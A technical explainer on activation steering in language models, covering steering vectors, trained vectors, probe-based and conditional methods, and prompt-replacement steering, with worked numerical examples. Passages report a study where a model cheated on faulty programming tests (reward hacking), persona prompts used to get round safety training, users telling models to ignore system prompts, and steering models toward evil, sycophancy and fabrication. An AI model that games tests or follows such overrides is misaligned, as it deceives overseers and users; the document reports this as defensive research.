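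The same vector can also work on some inputs and have a weak, absent or reversed effect on others, according to earlier findings cited in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026). The hypothesis is therefore better understood as an approximation, and developers have to check how well it holds for each attribute.

### After the last layer: a fixed bias on the logits

The effect of a steering vector is easiest to calculate at the very end of the network. Let $h$ be the final hidden state after normalisation, and let $u_w$ be the output vector of token $w$, meaning its entry in the unembedding matrix. The token's logit is the dot product $u_w \cdot h$. Adding $\alpha v$ to the state gives

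$$z_{\text{new}}(w) = u_w \cdot (h + \alpha v) = z_{\text{old}}(w) + \alpha\,(u_w \cdot v)$$

The added term doesn't contain $h$, so it is a fixed bias on the token's logit, the same for every text and at every step. The softmax gives each token an unnormalised weight of $e^{z(w)}$, which the bias multiplies by $e^{\alpha (u_w \cdot v)}$. If $v$ has a dot product of 0.5 with the output vector of "wonderful" and the strength $\alpha$ is 4, the logit of "wonderful" rises by 2 and its weight grows by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4.

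The vector usually changes the logits of the other tokens too. In the three-word vocabulary used earlier, "cold", "good" and "wonderful" had logits of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose the dot products for "cold" and "good" are −0.25 and 0.25. At strength 4 the logits become 1, 2 and 2, so "cold" drops from 67% to 16%, while "good" and "wonderful" rise to 42% each.

This kind of control does not depend on context. After "The soup was not", the logit of "wonderful" gets the same bias of 2, although the word would now complete a complaint. A developer could get an identical result by adding the biases directly to the logits.

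The calculation changes a little if the developer adds the vector before the final normalisation, which divides the hidden state by a measure of its size. Dividing the state (4, 3) by its length gives (0.8, 0.6). Adding (0, 1) before dividing gives (0.71, 0.71), and adding (0, 27) gives (0.13, 0.99). The bias now depends somewhat on the text, because each state has a different size. As the added vector gets larger, the normalised state approaches the same value for every text. The next-token probabilities then also become nearly the same, so the model would write the same few words repeatedly.

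### Why an earlier layer gives a context-dependent effect

Turner and colleagues call their vectors "virtual bias terms", and the addition is indeed the same at every layer and for every text, but its effect on the later layers varies.

The same steering vector can change a unit's output by different amounts depending on the text. For example, suppose a unit in a later feed-forward block outputs its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise, and the steering vector adds 2 to the input. If the text alone gives an input of −3, the output remains 0. If the text gives −1, the output rises from 0 to 1, and if it gives 3, the output rises from 3 to 5. A real network contains thousands of such units in every layer.

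Attention is a second source of variation, because later heads compute queries, keys and values from the steered states, so the vector can change which earlier tokens a head attends to. After "The soup was not", later layers can combine the added positivity with the negation and favour "bad" over "wonderful". They may not, which is one reason steering results are hard to predict without running the model. The changes also reach later tokens through the cache, even if the developer stops adding the vector.

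### Choosing the layer, the tokens and the strength

The best layer for adding the direction is usually in the middle of the network. At early layers the model may not yet have computed the attribute from the words, and at late layers few layers remain to turn the change into suitable text. When Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer, the largest effects came at layer 13 in the 7B model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model, which has 40 layers. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) steers at layer 40 of a larger model so that half the network can still act on the change. The best layer can be much earlier. It was layer 6 of 48 for Turner and colleagues' wedding vector, perhaps because a topic depends more directly on vocabulary than refusal does.

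Developers also differ in which tokens they steer. ActAdd changes a few positions near the start, Panickssery and colleagues steer every token after the prompt, and *From Behavior to Mechanism* steers the prompt tokens as well. The effect of instructions can fade as the text grows. Repeating the addition keeps the steering signal from fading in this way, but it also interferes with everything else the model is doing.

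*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this interference with trained vectors for 50 concepts unrelated to mathematics. Steering every token lowered accuracy on a small set of school maths problems by 68 to 90 percentage points across three models. Accuracy for the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, fell from 97% to 7%. When a prompt asked for the same concepts instead, the model still scored 93%, so bringing up an irrelevant subject explains little of the loss. Steering only a few prompt tokens lowered accuracy much less.

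Strengths from different studies are not directly comparable, because the size of the change depends on the length of the vector as well as the strength $\alpha$. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) scales each vector to length 1, so that $\alpha$ alone sets the size of the change. Without this scaling, a strength of 1 adds the full average difference between the two groups of texts. For a vector of length 6, a strength of 2 makes the same change as a strength of 12 with the scaled vector.

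Developers find these settings by trial and error. Testing 11 strengths at each of 32 layers takes 352 runs for one attribute. Bao and colleagues note that choosing the strength alone can require hundreds of sampled responses per vector. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) searches over the layer to record from, the layer to add to and the strength, then reports the best accuracy it finds. These results show what a vector can achieve after tuning, so a developer who picks reasonable settings without a search should expect lower accuracy.

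### Trained vectors

A difference in means describes how the model's states differ when it reads two kinds of text. The calculation never checks what the model writes after someone adds the vector. Training can optimise for that directly. In the simplest version in *AxBench*, gradient descent adjusts $v$ to make responses $y$ that contain the concept more probable after an instruction $x$:

$$\max_v \sum_t \log P\big(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x;\ h \leftarrow h + v\big)$$

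The model's weights stay frozen, and only the direction is learned. For Gemma 3 4B, the direction is 2,560 numbers. Prompt tuning has the same objective but puts its learned vectors in the input.

Wu, Arora and colleagues also introduced ReFT-r1, short for rank-1 representation finetuning, which learns one vector $w$ for both detecting a concept and steering towards it. The detection score of token $i$ is $\max(0, h_i \cdot w)$. During training, the method averages the $k$ highest scores in a text and uses the result as the steering strength:

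$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \max(0, h_j \cdot w)\right) w$$

With $k = 2$ and top scores of 5 and 3, the strength would be 4. Each concept had 144 training examples. Half were responses that GPT-4o mini wrote to include the concept, and half were ordinary responses from the model itself. ReFT-r1 steered much better than the difference in means, but not as well as prompting.

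Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained vectors on preferences. Their method, Reference-free Preference Steering or RePS, uses pairs of responses to the same instruction: $y^c$ with the concept and $y$ without it. With the vector added, training increases the gap

$$\Delta^+ = \frac{\beta}{|y^c|}\log p_v(y^c \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log p_v(y \mid x)$$

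where $|y|$ is a response's length in tokens. The weight $\beta$ is larger when the unsteered model finds the response with the concept unlikely. An earlier method, BiPO, compared the steered model's probabilities with those of the original and so kept the two close together. Wu and colleagues argue that this holds steering back, because the desired outputs are often very unlikely for the original model. An answer to a programming question that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge is one example.

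RePS also trains for the opposite case. It removes the part of each hidden state that points along $v$, and then teaches the model to prefer the ordinary response:

$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{\max(0, h \cdot v)}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

If $v$ is (0, 2), this turns a state of (3, 4) into (3, 0). Training also draws the steering strength at random from a set of values, which makes the process more stable. On Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, vectors trained this way scored higher than those trained only to imitate responses.

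The team also used the vectors with negative strengths to suppress 20 kinds of output, such as telephone numbers, when users told the model to ignore its system prompt. On the 27B model, suppression scored 0.73 out of 2 with a vector and 0.28 with a system prompt placed before the user's message. The vector is added to the hidden states whatever the user writes, so the user can't cancel it as they can an instruction. In a separate test where users didn't try to override the instructions, prompting suppressed output better than the vectors did.

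Bao and colleagues learned the strength $\alpha$ together with $v$, which removed the need to search for it. Their analysis showed that a higher learning rate for one requires a lower rate for the other. It also led them to start $\alpha$ at a multiple of the square root of the number of entries in the hidden state. For a state with 2,304 entries, that square root is 48. A developer still has to tune the training settings once for each layer of a model, but can then reuse them for any number of attributes.

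The difference in means is still quicker to compute because it needs no gradients. Panickssery and colleagues made a vector in under five minutes on a single GPU.

### A test on summaries

Tests with multiple-choice questions and short continuations give little evidence of whether steered text is usable. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, tested difference-in-means vectors on summarization, where the output must agree with the source as well as show the requested attribute. They steered topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability in 13 Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

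The source texts came from three datasets. SAMSum contains short messenger chats, NEWTS contains news articles with human summaries focused on two different topics, and the arXiv dataset contains scientific papers averaging about 6,000 tokens. The team prompted for one-sentence summaries on SAMSum, three-sentence summaries on NEWTS and ten-sentence summaries on arXiv. In most settings, they tested 250 source texts that they had not used to make the vectors.

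For sentiment, toxicity and readability, the team derived each vector from 100 pairs of texts written by Claude 3 Sonnet. For each topic, they contrasted its description with those of 49 other topics. They added the vectors, without scaling them to length 1, at middle-to-late layers and at strengths from −5 to 5. They measured the attributes with automatic classifiers, fluency with perplexity, repetition with the share of distinct word pairs, and content by comparison with the human summaries.

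The following averages are for Llama 1B on news articles. "Prompt for" means prompting for the topic, positive sentiment, simple language or toxic language, and "prompt against" means prompting for a different topic or the opposite attribute.

| Attribute | Strength −2 | Strength −1 | Prompt against | Neutral prompt | Prompt for | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (−1 to 1) | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
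| Topic (0 to 1) | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 14.3 | 13.7 | 15.2 | 12.6 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 11.1 |
| Toxicity (0 to 1) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

At strength 1, steering did about as well as a prompt on sentiment, topic and simple language. It clearly beat prompting on sentiment and topic only at strength 2, where the quality of the text had begun to decline. For example, doubling the strength made the summaries harder to read again.

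To check the automatic measures, Braun and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate 250 summaries at each strength from 0 to 1. These are some of the results for what is evidently the readability vector:

| Strength | Faithful to the source | Fluent | Simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| −1 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| −0.5 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
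| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

Most of the change in simplicity happened by strength 1 in either direction, with little loss of quality. Between 1 and 2, fluency fell by half and the summaries became less simple. The usable range depends on the attribute. In Llama 8B, similarity to the human summaries held steady up to about 1.5 for sentiment but dropped substantially above 1 for toxicity.

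**Invented facts.** The first kind of damage is false detail that suits the requested attribute. One article reported criticism of the airline Finnair over its claim that it did not fly over Ukraine. With the positive sentiment vector at 1.5, Llama 1B wrote that people had praised Finnair for reassuring passengers. Human evaluation of 25 summaries per setting found these numbers of contradictions with the source:

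| Model and attribute | Strength −1.5 | No steering | Strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, sentiment | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Llama 1B, readability | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Llama 8B, sentiment | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama 8B, readability | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Controlling sentiment caused more errors than controlling readability, which makes sense because making a summary of bad news cheerful requires changing its content, whereas simplifying it only requires changing the wording. The samples are small, and the differences for the 8B model could easily be due to chance.

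At higher strengths, the models began to repeat words associated with the vector. With the toxicity vector at strength 5, Llama 1B wrote one swear word over and over. Braun and colleagues suggest that strong steering pushes hidden states outside the range that occurred in training. The effect of normalisation described above may contribute, since each layer's blocks also normalise their input.

Toxicity was the hardest attribute to induce. Llama 8B showed almost none below strength 2, probably because of its safety training. The summaries weren't toxic to begin with, so subtracting the vector couldn't make them measurably less toxic. But at strength −1.5, Llama 1B turned an article about energy bills rising by 55% into an account of "positive trends" in family life. The non-toxic training texts were neutral or constructive, so subtracting the vector probably also adds some warmth. Adding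 the toxicity vector also made sentiment more negative. Otherwise, until the text degraded, the vectors had little effect on attributes they weren't meant to change.

**Comparison with prompting.** Steering gave stronger control than prompting in small models. Both methods worked better in larger models, but prompting improved more, and the two were about equal there. Steering harmed text quality less in larger models, while prompting had almost no effect on quality at any size. The prompts were short additions such as "using simple and easy to understand language", with no examples, so more careful prompts might have done better. The vectors could also have been improved, because the team chose layers by rules of thumb and did not test trained vectors.

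Combining a vector with a matching prompt gave the strongest control. In Gemma 12B, a strength of 0.5 with a prompt moved average sentiment to about 0.5 in the requested direction. Without the prompt, this took a strength of about 1.5. Text quality holds up at the smaller strength. In Llama 3B, toxicity rose strongly at moderate strengths only with both methods. However, the combination doesn't protect against excessive steering. In a small Qwen model, adding a prompt to topic steering at strengths above 1 made the summaries match the human ones less well than steering alone.

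Braun and colleagues also tried skipping the addition at tokens where it seemed unnecessary. At each step they projected the hidden state onto the line through the average negative and average positive training states, and added nothing if the projection was already past the positive average. In Gemma 4B this reduced the damage to the text but also weakened control over the attribute.

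## Computing a new hidden-state change for every token

A fixed steering vector for positive sentiment makes the same change to the hidden states whether the text is a glowing review or a complaint. When the text already has the desired attribute, the change brings little benefit and can still harm fluency. Other methods compute the change from the current hidden states, so it can differ from one token to the next. They all need a way to measure the attribute in those states, usually a small classifier.

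### Following a classifier's gradient

The Plug and Play Language Model edits the key-value cache, because later tokens depend on earlier ones only through it. *Plug and Play Language Models* gives this procedure for each new token:

1. The model processes the text as usual and computes the next-token distribution $p$.
2. A small attribute model estimates $\log p(a \mid x)$, the log probability that the text $x$ has the attribute $a$.
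3. Backpropagation through the network gives the gradient of this estimate with respect to the keys and values in the cache $H$. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the cache raises the estimate fastest.
4. The change $\Delta H$, which starts at zero, moves a short distance along the gradient. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat with the changed cache, for 3 to 10 updates in all.
5. The model computes a new distribution $\tilde p$ from the changed cache, and the program draws the next token from a mixture of $\tilde p$ and $p$.

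The update in step 4 is

$$\Delta H \leftarrow \Delta H + \eta\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert^{\kappa}}, \qquad g = \nabla_{\Delta H} \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\kappa$ controls how much the length of the step depends on the steepness of the gradient. With $\kappa = 1$, the length doesn't depend on the steepness.

The simplest attribute model is a list of words. Its score is the logarithm of the listed words' total next-token probability. In the earlier example, "cold" had a probability of 67%, "good" 24% and "wonderful" 9%, so a list containing "good" and "wonderful" scores log 0.33. Raising this score also made related words outside the list more likely. One sample steered towards science used "question" and "philosophers" before any listed word appeared.

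For sentiment, the attribute model is a one-layer classifier applied to the average of the model's output states. The classifier should also account for the next token, but gradients can't pass through the random choice of a token. The method therefore feeds the model an average of all token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities, instead of a sampled token.

Maximising the attribute score alone soon produces unnatural text that the classifier rates highly. Two parts of the method keep the output close to what the original model would write. The update includes a penalty, with a weight of 0.01, on the KL divergence between $\tilde p$ and $p$. The mixture in step 5 then gives each token $v$ a probability proportional to

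$$\tilde p(v)^{\gamma}\, p(v)^{1-\gamma}$$

with $\gamma$ usually between 0.8 and 0.95. If the changed cache gives "cold", "good" and "wonderful" 10%, 30% and 60%, a $\gamma$ of 0.8 turns these into 17%, 34% and 49%. The mixture matters most for tokens that were very unlikely to begin with. For a token with an original probability of one in a million, the second factor is only 0.06, however strongly the changed cache favours it.

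An optional last step works on whole texts. The user generates several, discards the repetitive ones and keeps the one with the highest attribute score. The experiments used a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters, and annotators judged both the attribute and fluency, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Version | On topic | Fluency (topic) | Right sentiment | Fluency (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, one sample | 11% | 3.60 | 19% | 3.54 |
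| Original model, best of several | 16% | 3.68 | 42% | 3.65 |
| Changed cache, one sample | 47% | 3.39 | 40% | 2.79 |
| Changed cache, best of several | 52% | 3.52 | 74% | 3.29 |

For topic control, most of the improvement came from changing the cache. Choosing among GPT-2's ordinary samples helped little because they are rarely about subjects such as the military or outer space. For sentiment, choosing the best ordinary sample worked about as well as changing the cache and gave more fluent text, but accuracy rose well above 42% only when the two methods were combined. Perplexity did not reflect the loss of fluency caused by changing the cache. It was 42.1 for single samples from the original model and 41.8 with the changed cache, while the annotators' fluency rating fell from 3.54 to 2.79.

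In direct comparisons, the best-of-several version of Plug and Play did about as well as CTRL, which is almost five times as large. It scored 56% on topic against CTRL's 50%, and 70% on sentiment against CTRL's 77%. With a toxicity classifier, Plug and Play also cut the rate of toxic output from 64% to 5% on prompts designed to provoke it. The repeated forward and backward passes make the method slow.

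### The smallest change that satisfies a probe

If a classifier is linear, its gradient points along the same line for every hidden state, so there is no need for a step-by-step search. Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, calculate the change directly. At each layer they train a linear probe, a classifier with a single weight vector $w$, which estimates the probability of an unwanted attribute as $\sigma(w \cdot h)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The user sets a limit $p$ on this probability. Since $\sigma$ always increases, $\sigma(w \cdot h) \le p$ means the same as

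$$w \cdot h \le b, \qquad b = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose a hidden state $h$ exceeds the limit. The aim is to find the shortest vector $\theta$ for which $h + \theta$ doesn't. Any $\theta$ is the sum of a part along $w$ and a part $r$ at right angles to it, so $\theta = c\,w + r$ with $w \cdot r = 0$. Then

$$w \cdot (h + \theta) = w \cdot h + c\,\lVert w \rVert^2, \qquad \lVert \theta \rVert^2 = c^2 \lVert w \rVert^2 + \lVert r \rVert^2$$

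The part $r$ makes the change longer without affecting the probe's score, so the best choice is $r = 0$. The shortest remaining change brings the score exactly to $b$:

$$\theta = \frac{b - w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

If $h$ is already within the limit, $\theta$ is zero.

A probe for negative sentiment might have $w = (1, -2)$ and a limit of 27%, which makes $b$ about −1. The state (2, −1) has a score of 4, or a 98% probability of being negative. Since $\lVert w \rVert^2 = 5$, the multiplier is (−1 − 4)/5 = −1 and the change is (−1, 2). The new state is (1, 1), with a score of −1. The state (1, 0.5) has a score of 0, or 50%, and needs a change of only (−0.2, 0.4). The state (0, 1) stays as it is because its probability, 12%, is already below the limit. LiSeCo therefore works like a steering vector whose strength depends on the hidden state. A lower limit works the same way, so a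 user can also request a range of probabilities.

The formula guarantees that the probe's score at that layer is within the limit right after the change, but it guarantees nothing about the text. Cheng and Amo Alonso prove that the text's attribute score would also be within the limit if, for every possible hidden state, the probe's score equalled the attribute score of the text that the remaining layers produce. They acknowledge that this condition rarely holds. The total change across layers is also not necessarily the smallest possible, because the method treats each layer separately.

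The experiments applied LiSeCo to Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B, at every layer after the eighth. The probes' scores stayed in the requested ranges. Stricter limits produced fewer toxic or negative texts, but even the strictest didn't eliminate them. Switching from English to Spanish worked almost perfectly on familiar kinds of text, though Gemma took several tokens to switch. Perplexity stayed close to that of the unsteered models. The classifiers that scored the outputs for toxicity and sentiment had also labelled the probes' training texts, so an independent classifier might give less favourable results.

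### Conditions, caps and floors

Another way to avoid unnecessary steering is to keep the strength fixed but add the vector only in certain contexts. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a method called CAST, which uses a second vector $c$ to recognise a type of prompt, such as a harmful request. In its basic form, CAST compares the hidden state with its projection onto $c$, which comes down to

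$$\frac{|h \cdot c|}{\lVert h \rVert\, \lVert c \rVert}$$

If this number is on the chosen side of a threshold, CAST adds the steering vector for the rest of the response. A search over training prompts picks the threshold, the side and the layer. With a refusal vector, the model Hermes 2 Pro refused 83% of harmful prompts, up from 19%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 1% to 2.4%. Adding the same kind of vector without checking the threshold increased refusals of both kinds of prompt.

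How a method detects the condition can matter a lot. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) steered models in opposite directions depending on whether an argument was logically valid. On a Llama model, a variant called K-CAST raised accuracy by up to 15 percentage points and was much more effective than CAST. The two had similar effects on a Qwen model.

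*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) also selects which entries of the hidden state to change. One gate excludes entries whose values don't reliably differ between toxic and non-toxic training texts. At each token, a second gate estimates whether an entry's current value fits the toxic or the non-toxic texts better. If an entry averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in non-toxic text, with the same spread in both, the gate leaves a value of 0.4 unchanged and allows steering at 1.6. Without steering, Gemma 3 4B wrote toxic continuations 6.5% of the time. DSAS, which scales the steering vector by a probe's output, reduced this to 3.5%, and adding the two gates reduced it to 0.5% under the same limit on lost capability.

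Caps and floors limit the projection of the hidden state onto a direction. For a vector $v$ of length 1 and a threshold $\tau$, they are

$$\text{cap: } h \leftarrow h - \max(0,\ v \cdot h - \tau)\,v, \qquad \text{floor: } h \leftarrow h + \max(0,\ \tau - v \cdot h)\,v$$

With a floor of 2, a state with a projection of 0.5 moves by 1.5, and one with a projection of 3 doesn't move. The cap is the same as LiSeCo's formula when $w$ has length 1. LiSeCo gets its direction and threshold from a trained classifier and a probability the user chooses, whereas the usual caps and floors take both from recorded hidden states.

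In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a floor to keep chat models in their usual role of helpful assistant. Their direction is a model's average state when it answers normally minus its average state when it plays characters such as a ghost or a pirate. They set the floor at the 25th percentile of projections in recorded responses, which was close to the average for normal answers. The floor had to act on several layers at once, 8 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. The floor cut harmful responses to prompts that used a persona to get around safety training by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

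Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, compared a cap with adding a fixed vector. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks with faulty tests that it could pass only by cheating. The cap lowered the rate of cheating from 27% to 3%, and the model solved 77% of the original tasks, compared with 75% before. At one strength, adding a fixed vector lowered cheating to 0%, and the model again solved 77%. These results don't show that the cap had fewer side effects, although Meek and colleagues argue that smaller and less frequent changes should. With 60 runs per setting, the experiment could have missed a small difference. The fixed additions may also have been too mild at these strengths to do much harm.

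*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) rotates the hidden state instead of adding to it, and only if the state already points towards the feature. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) uses the way prompts change hidden states to learn how strongly to change the hidden state at each token.

### Errors on altered states

All these methods depend on a classifier, probe or direction fitted to hidden states from ordinary text. Steering moves the hidden states away from the ones used for fitting, so measurements of the attribute may be less accurate.

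Even on ordinary text, a probe, like a steering vector, can pick up features that merely accompany the attribute. Suppose that in the LiSeCo example only the second number affects the sentiment of the output, while the first tracks length and got its weight because negative training reviews were often long. The probe then gives the state (6, 2) a score of 2 and marks it as negative, although its second number leads to a positive text. The state (−4, −1), which leads to a negative text, gets a score of −2 and passes. LiSeCo would correct the first state instead of the second and still satisfy its guarantee.

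Gradient search makes the problem worse because it moves towards anything that raises the classifier's score, including the classifier's mistakes. This is why Plug and Play needs its KL penalty and mixture. Smaller changes and a threshold that the model often reaches without steering, such as Lu and colleagues' floor, also reduce the risk.

Probes can fail on unfamiliar text, as Cheng and Amo Alonso found when they steered English prompts towards Spanish. For Gemma, the average probability that the output was Spanish fell from 0.91 on text like the training data to 0.61 on European Parliament proceedings and 0.29 on code. Gemma often wrote French or Portuguese instead. The probes had learned only to tell English from Spanish, so they may well have scored other Romance languages as Spanish. Llama and Mistral did much better on code, at 0.89 and 0.93. Thresholds can also fail to transfer. When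 Meek and colleagues moved from programming to questions in ordinary language, the distribution of projections changed, and they had to set new thresholds using 91 examples.

Classifiers that score finished text can be wrong too. In the Plug and Play experiments, a classifier labelled as positive 78% of the texts from a GPT-2 model fine-tuned for positivity. Annotators who compared those texts with Plug and Play's judged only 13% of them to be positive.

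### Searching a learned latent space

Another approach is to choose a representation of the whole text before the model starts to write. An encoder network turns each training sentence into a point in a latent space, and a second network turns that point into a prefix from which the frozen language model can reproduce the sentence. To control an attribute, a program searches for a suitable point and gives the model the matching prefix. The search resembles Plug and Play's, but the control signal enters through the input.

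LatentOps, one such method, uses classifiers to move a point towards the desired attribute. *Controllable Text Generation via Probability Density Estimation in the Latent Space* (2022) points out that the regions for different attributes have irregular shapes, so the search can get stuck at a poor solution. Averaging two good points can also give one outside both regions. The paper's method, PriorControl, trains an invertible network that maps the points for each attribute onto a simple bell-shaped distribution. To write a positive review, the program draws a point from the positive distribution, maps it back to the latent space and generates the review from the resulting prefix, without a search.

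To strengthen the attribute, the program can also move away from the opposite one:

$$z = \alpha z_{\text{positive}} + (1 - \alpha)\, z_{\text{negative}}$$

If the two points are at 2 and −2 on some axis, an $\alpha$ of 1.1 gives 2.4. In automatic tests, PriorControl reached 97% accuracy on sentiment, and 99.7% with this extension. LatentOps reached 91%. Plug and Play reached 80%, and was much more accurate on negative texts (97%) than positive ones (63%). PriorControl also had the lowest perplexity of the three, at 54, compared with 59 for LatentOps and 63 for Plug and Play.

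*UniSteer* (2026) applies a related idea to the residual stream. It trains a generative model on hidden states from many texts, each paired with a written description of an attribute, so that a user can describe the desired change in words. Such a model can learn which hidden states occur in real text with the attribute, while a linear probe learns only a boundary between two groups of hidden states.

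## When changing hidden states reproduces a prompt

A prompt influences later tokens only through the model's hidden states. Recording all the states that follow a prompt and inserting them into a run without it would therefore produce the same output. Such a recording would fit only one text, so the practical question is whether a simpler change that works for any text can produce nearly the same output.

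### The effect of a prompt on each token

Heyman and Vandeputte measured what a prompt does to hidden states. They had a model answer a question with an added instruction, such as one to flatter the user. Then they ran the same answer through the model without the instruction and subtracted the second set of hidden states from the first. For token $i$ of the answer, at a given layer, the effect of the instruction is

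$$\Delta_i = h_i^{\text{with}} - h_i^{\text{without}}$$

Adding $\Delta_i$ to the unprompted state gives the prompted state exactly. A fixed steering vector can do this for every token only if the differences all have the same direction and length.

The second assumption is false. In Llama 3.2 3B, the instruction to flatter changed the hidden states strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. The large changes tended to occur at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could become either flattering or neutral.

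Some layers also added almost nothing to the prompt's effect except at the first few tokens of the question, while their neighbours added a lot. In eight of nine combinations of model and personality trait, the layer that earlier research had found best for steering was either the last layer with a large contribution or the one right after it. Most of the prompt's effect has built up by that point, which may partly explain why steering vectors work best in the middle of the network.

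### A learned strength for each token

Heyman and Vandeputte kept the first assumption and relaxed the second. They assumed that a token's unsteered hidden state contains enough information to predict how strongly the prompt would change it. This is plausible because the attention a token pays to the prompt depends on a query computed from its own state. Their method, prompt steering replacement, makes the change

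$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha\,\max(0,\ w \cdot h_i + b)\,z$$

Training learns the direction $z$, the weights $w$ and the number $b$, and the user sets the overall strength $\alpha$. Suppose $w = (1, -1)$, $b = -1$, $z = (0, 2)$ and $\alpha = 1$. The state (3, 1) gets a strength of 1 and moves to (3, 3), while the state (1, 1) gets a strength of 0 and doesn't move. This method pushes hardest where a prompt would, whereas a probe-based method such as LiSeCo pushes hardest where the attribute is furthest from its limit.

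For each trait, Heyman and Vandeputte sampled ten answers to every combination of 20 questions and five instructions, 1,000 in all, and discarded those that were incoherent or didn't show the trait. In the main version, training then minimised the squared difference between the steered and prompted hidden states. Because the method learns only from answers where the prompt worked, it can do better than the prompts it imitates.

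The test traits were evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Stronger steering produces more of the trait but less coherent text, so Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted the strength of each method until its average coherence matched prompting's. The table shows average trait scores out of 100. The mean-difference vector also comes from prompted hidden states, but they trained the other steering methods in the table to reproduce those states token by token.

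| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Fixed strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Strength per token, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Fixed strength, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Strength per token, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

For Qwen, replacement at all layers scored 83.9, well above prompting at 71.6 and the mean-difference vector at 34.8. The vector could produce the traits with a greater loss of coherence, reaching 74.8 when coherence was allowed to drop to 80 out of 100. On the two Llama models, replacement beat prompting by a point or less.

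Learning a strength for each token helped a lot when the method changed the hidden states at one layer. When it changed them at all layers, learning the strength made little difference, and on the smallest model the fixed strength did better. Most of the improvement over the mean difference therefore came from training the change to reproduce the prompted states and from applying it at all layers.

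Heyman and Vandeputte also checked how close each method came to the prompted hidden states. At the layer they changed, the single-layer methods left the states further from the prompted ones than no steering did. Later layers partly corrected this. In Llama 3.2 3B, replacement at all layers brought the states from layer 10 onwards closer to the prompted states than a differently worded instruction for the same trait did.

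One direction per layer is not enough for some instructions. For several kinds of formatting request in the IFEval benchmark, training barely reduced the gap between steered and prompted states. Some requests also contain details that a single direction for the whole category can't supply, such as the number of sections to write.

### One token doing the work of two

Replacement models approximate a prompt's effect but don't match it exactly. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) asked when an exact match is possible inside a single attention head. They also cite a method from *Prompt-Activation Duality* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) that steers by following a prompt's contributions to attention.

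Suppose the prompt is a single token $p$ placed after a text that ends with token $t$. As in the formula for a prefix's share of attention, the head's output is a weighted average of values, in which $t$ and $p$ have unnormalised weights $e_t$ and $e_p$. Together they contribute a total weight of $e_t + e_p$ and an average value of

$$\frac{e_t v_t + e_p v_p}{e_t + e_p}$$

If someone deletes $p$ and shifts the hidden state of $t$ so that $t$ alone has this total weight and this value, the head's output stays the same. Zhu and Zhu give a shift that does so:

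$$r = \frac{e_p}{e_t + e_p}\,(h_p - h_t) + c\,z$$

The first term moves the state of $t$ part of the way towards that of $p$, which produces the right value. The second term corrects the weight by moving the state by the required amount $c$ along a direction $z$ that changes how well the token's key matches the current query but leaves its value unchanged. The theorem requires only that such a direction exists. It usually does, because a head's values have far fewer entries than the hidden state, so many directions don't affect them.

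Suppose a head takes a token's value from the first number of its hidden state and its attention score from the second. If $t$ has the state (−1, 0), its value is −1 and its weight is $e^0 = 1$. If $p$ has the state (3, 1.10), its value is 3 and its weight is $e^{1.10} \approx 3$. Together they have a weight of 4 and a weighted average value of (−1 + 9)/4 = 2. A single token with the state (2, 1.39) has the same weight and value, so adding (3, 1.39) to $t$'s state has the same effect as including $p$. With four other tokens of weight 1 and value 0, the head's output is 8/8 = 1 with either the prompt or the shift, and −1/5 = −0.2 with neither.

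The match is exact for one query, but other tokens have different queries. Suppose a later token's query doubles every attention score. The weights become 1 for $t$, 9 for $p$ and 16 for the shifted token. The output is now 1.86 with the prompt and 1.60 with the shift.

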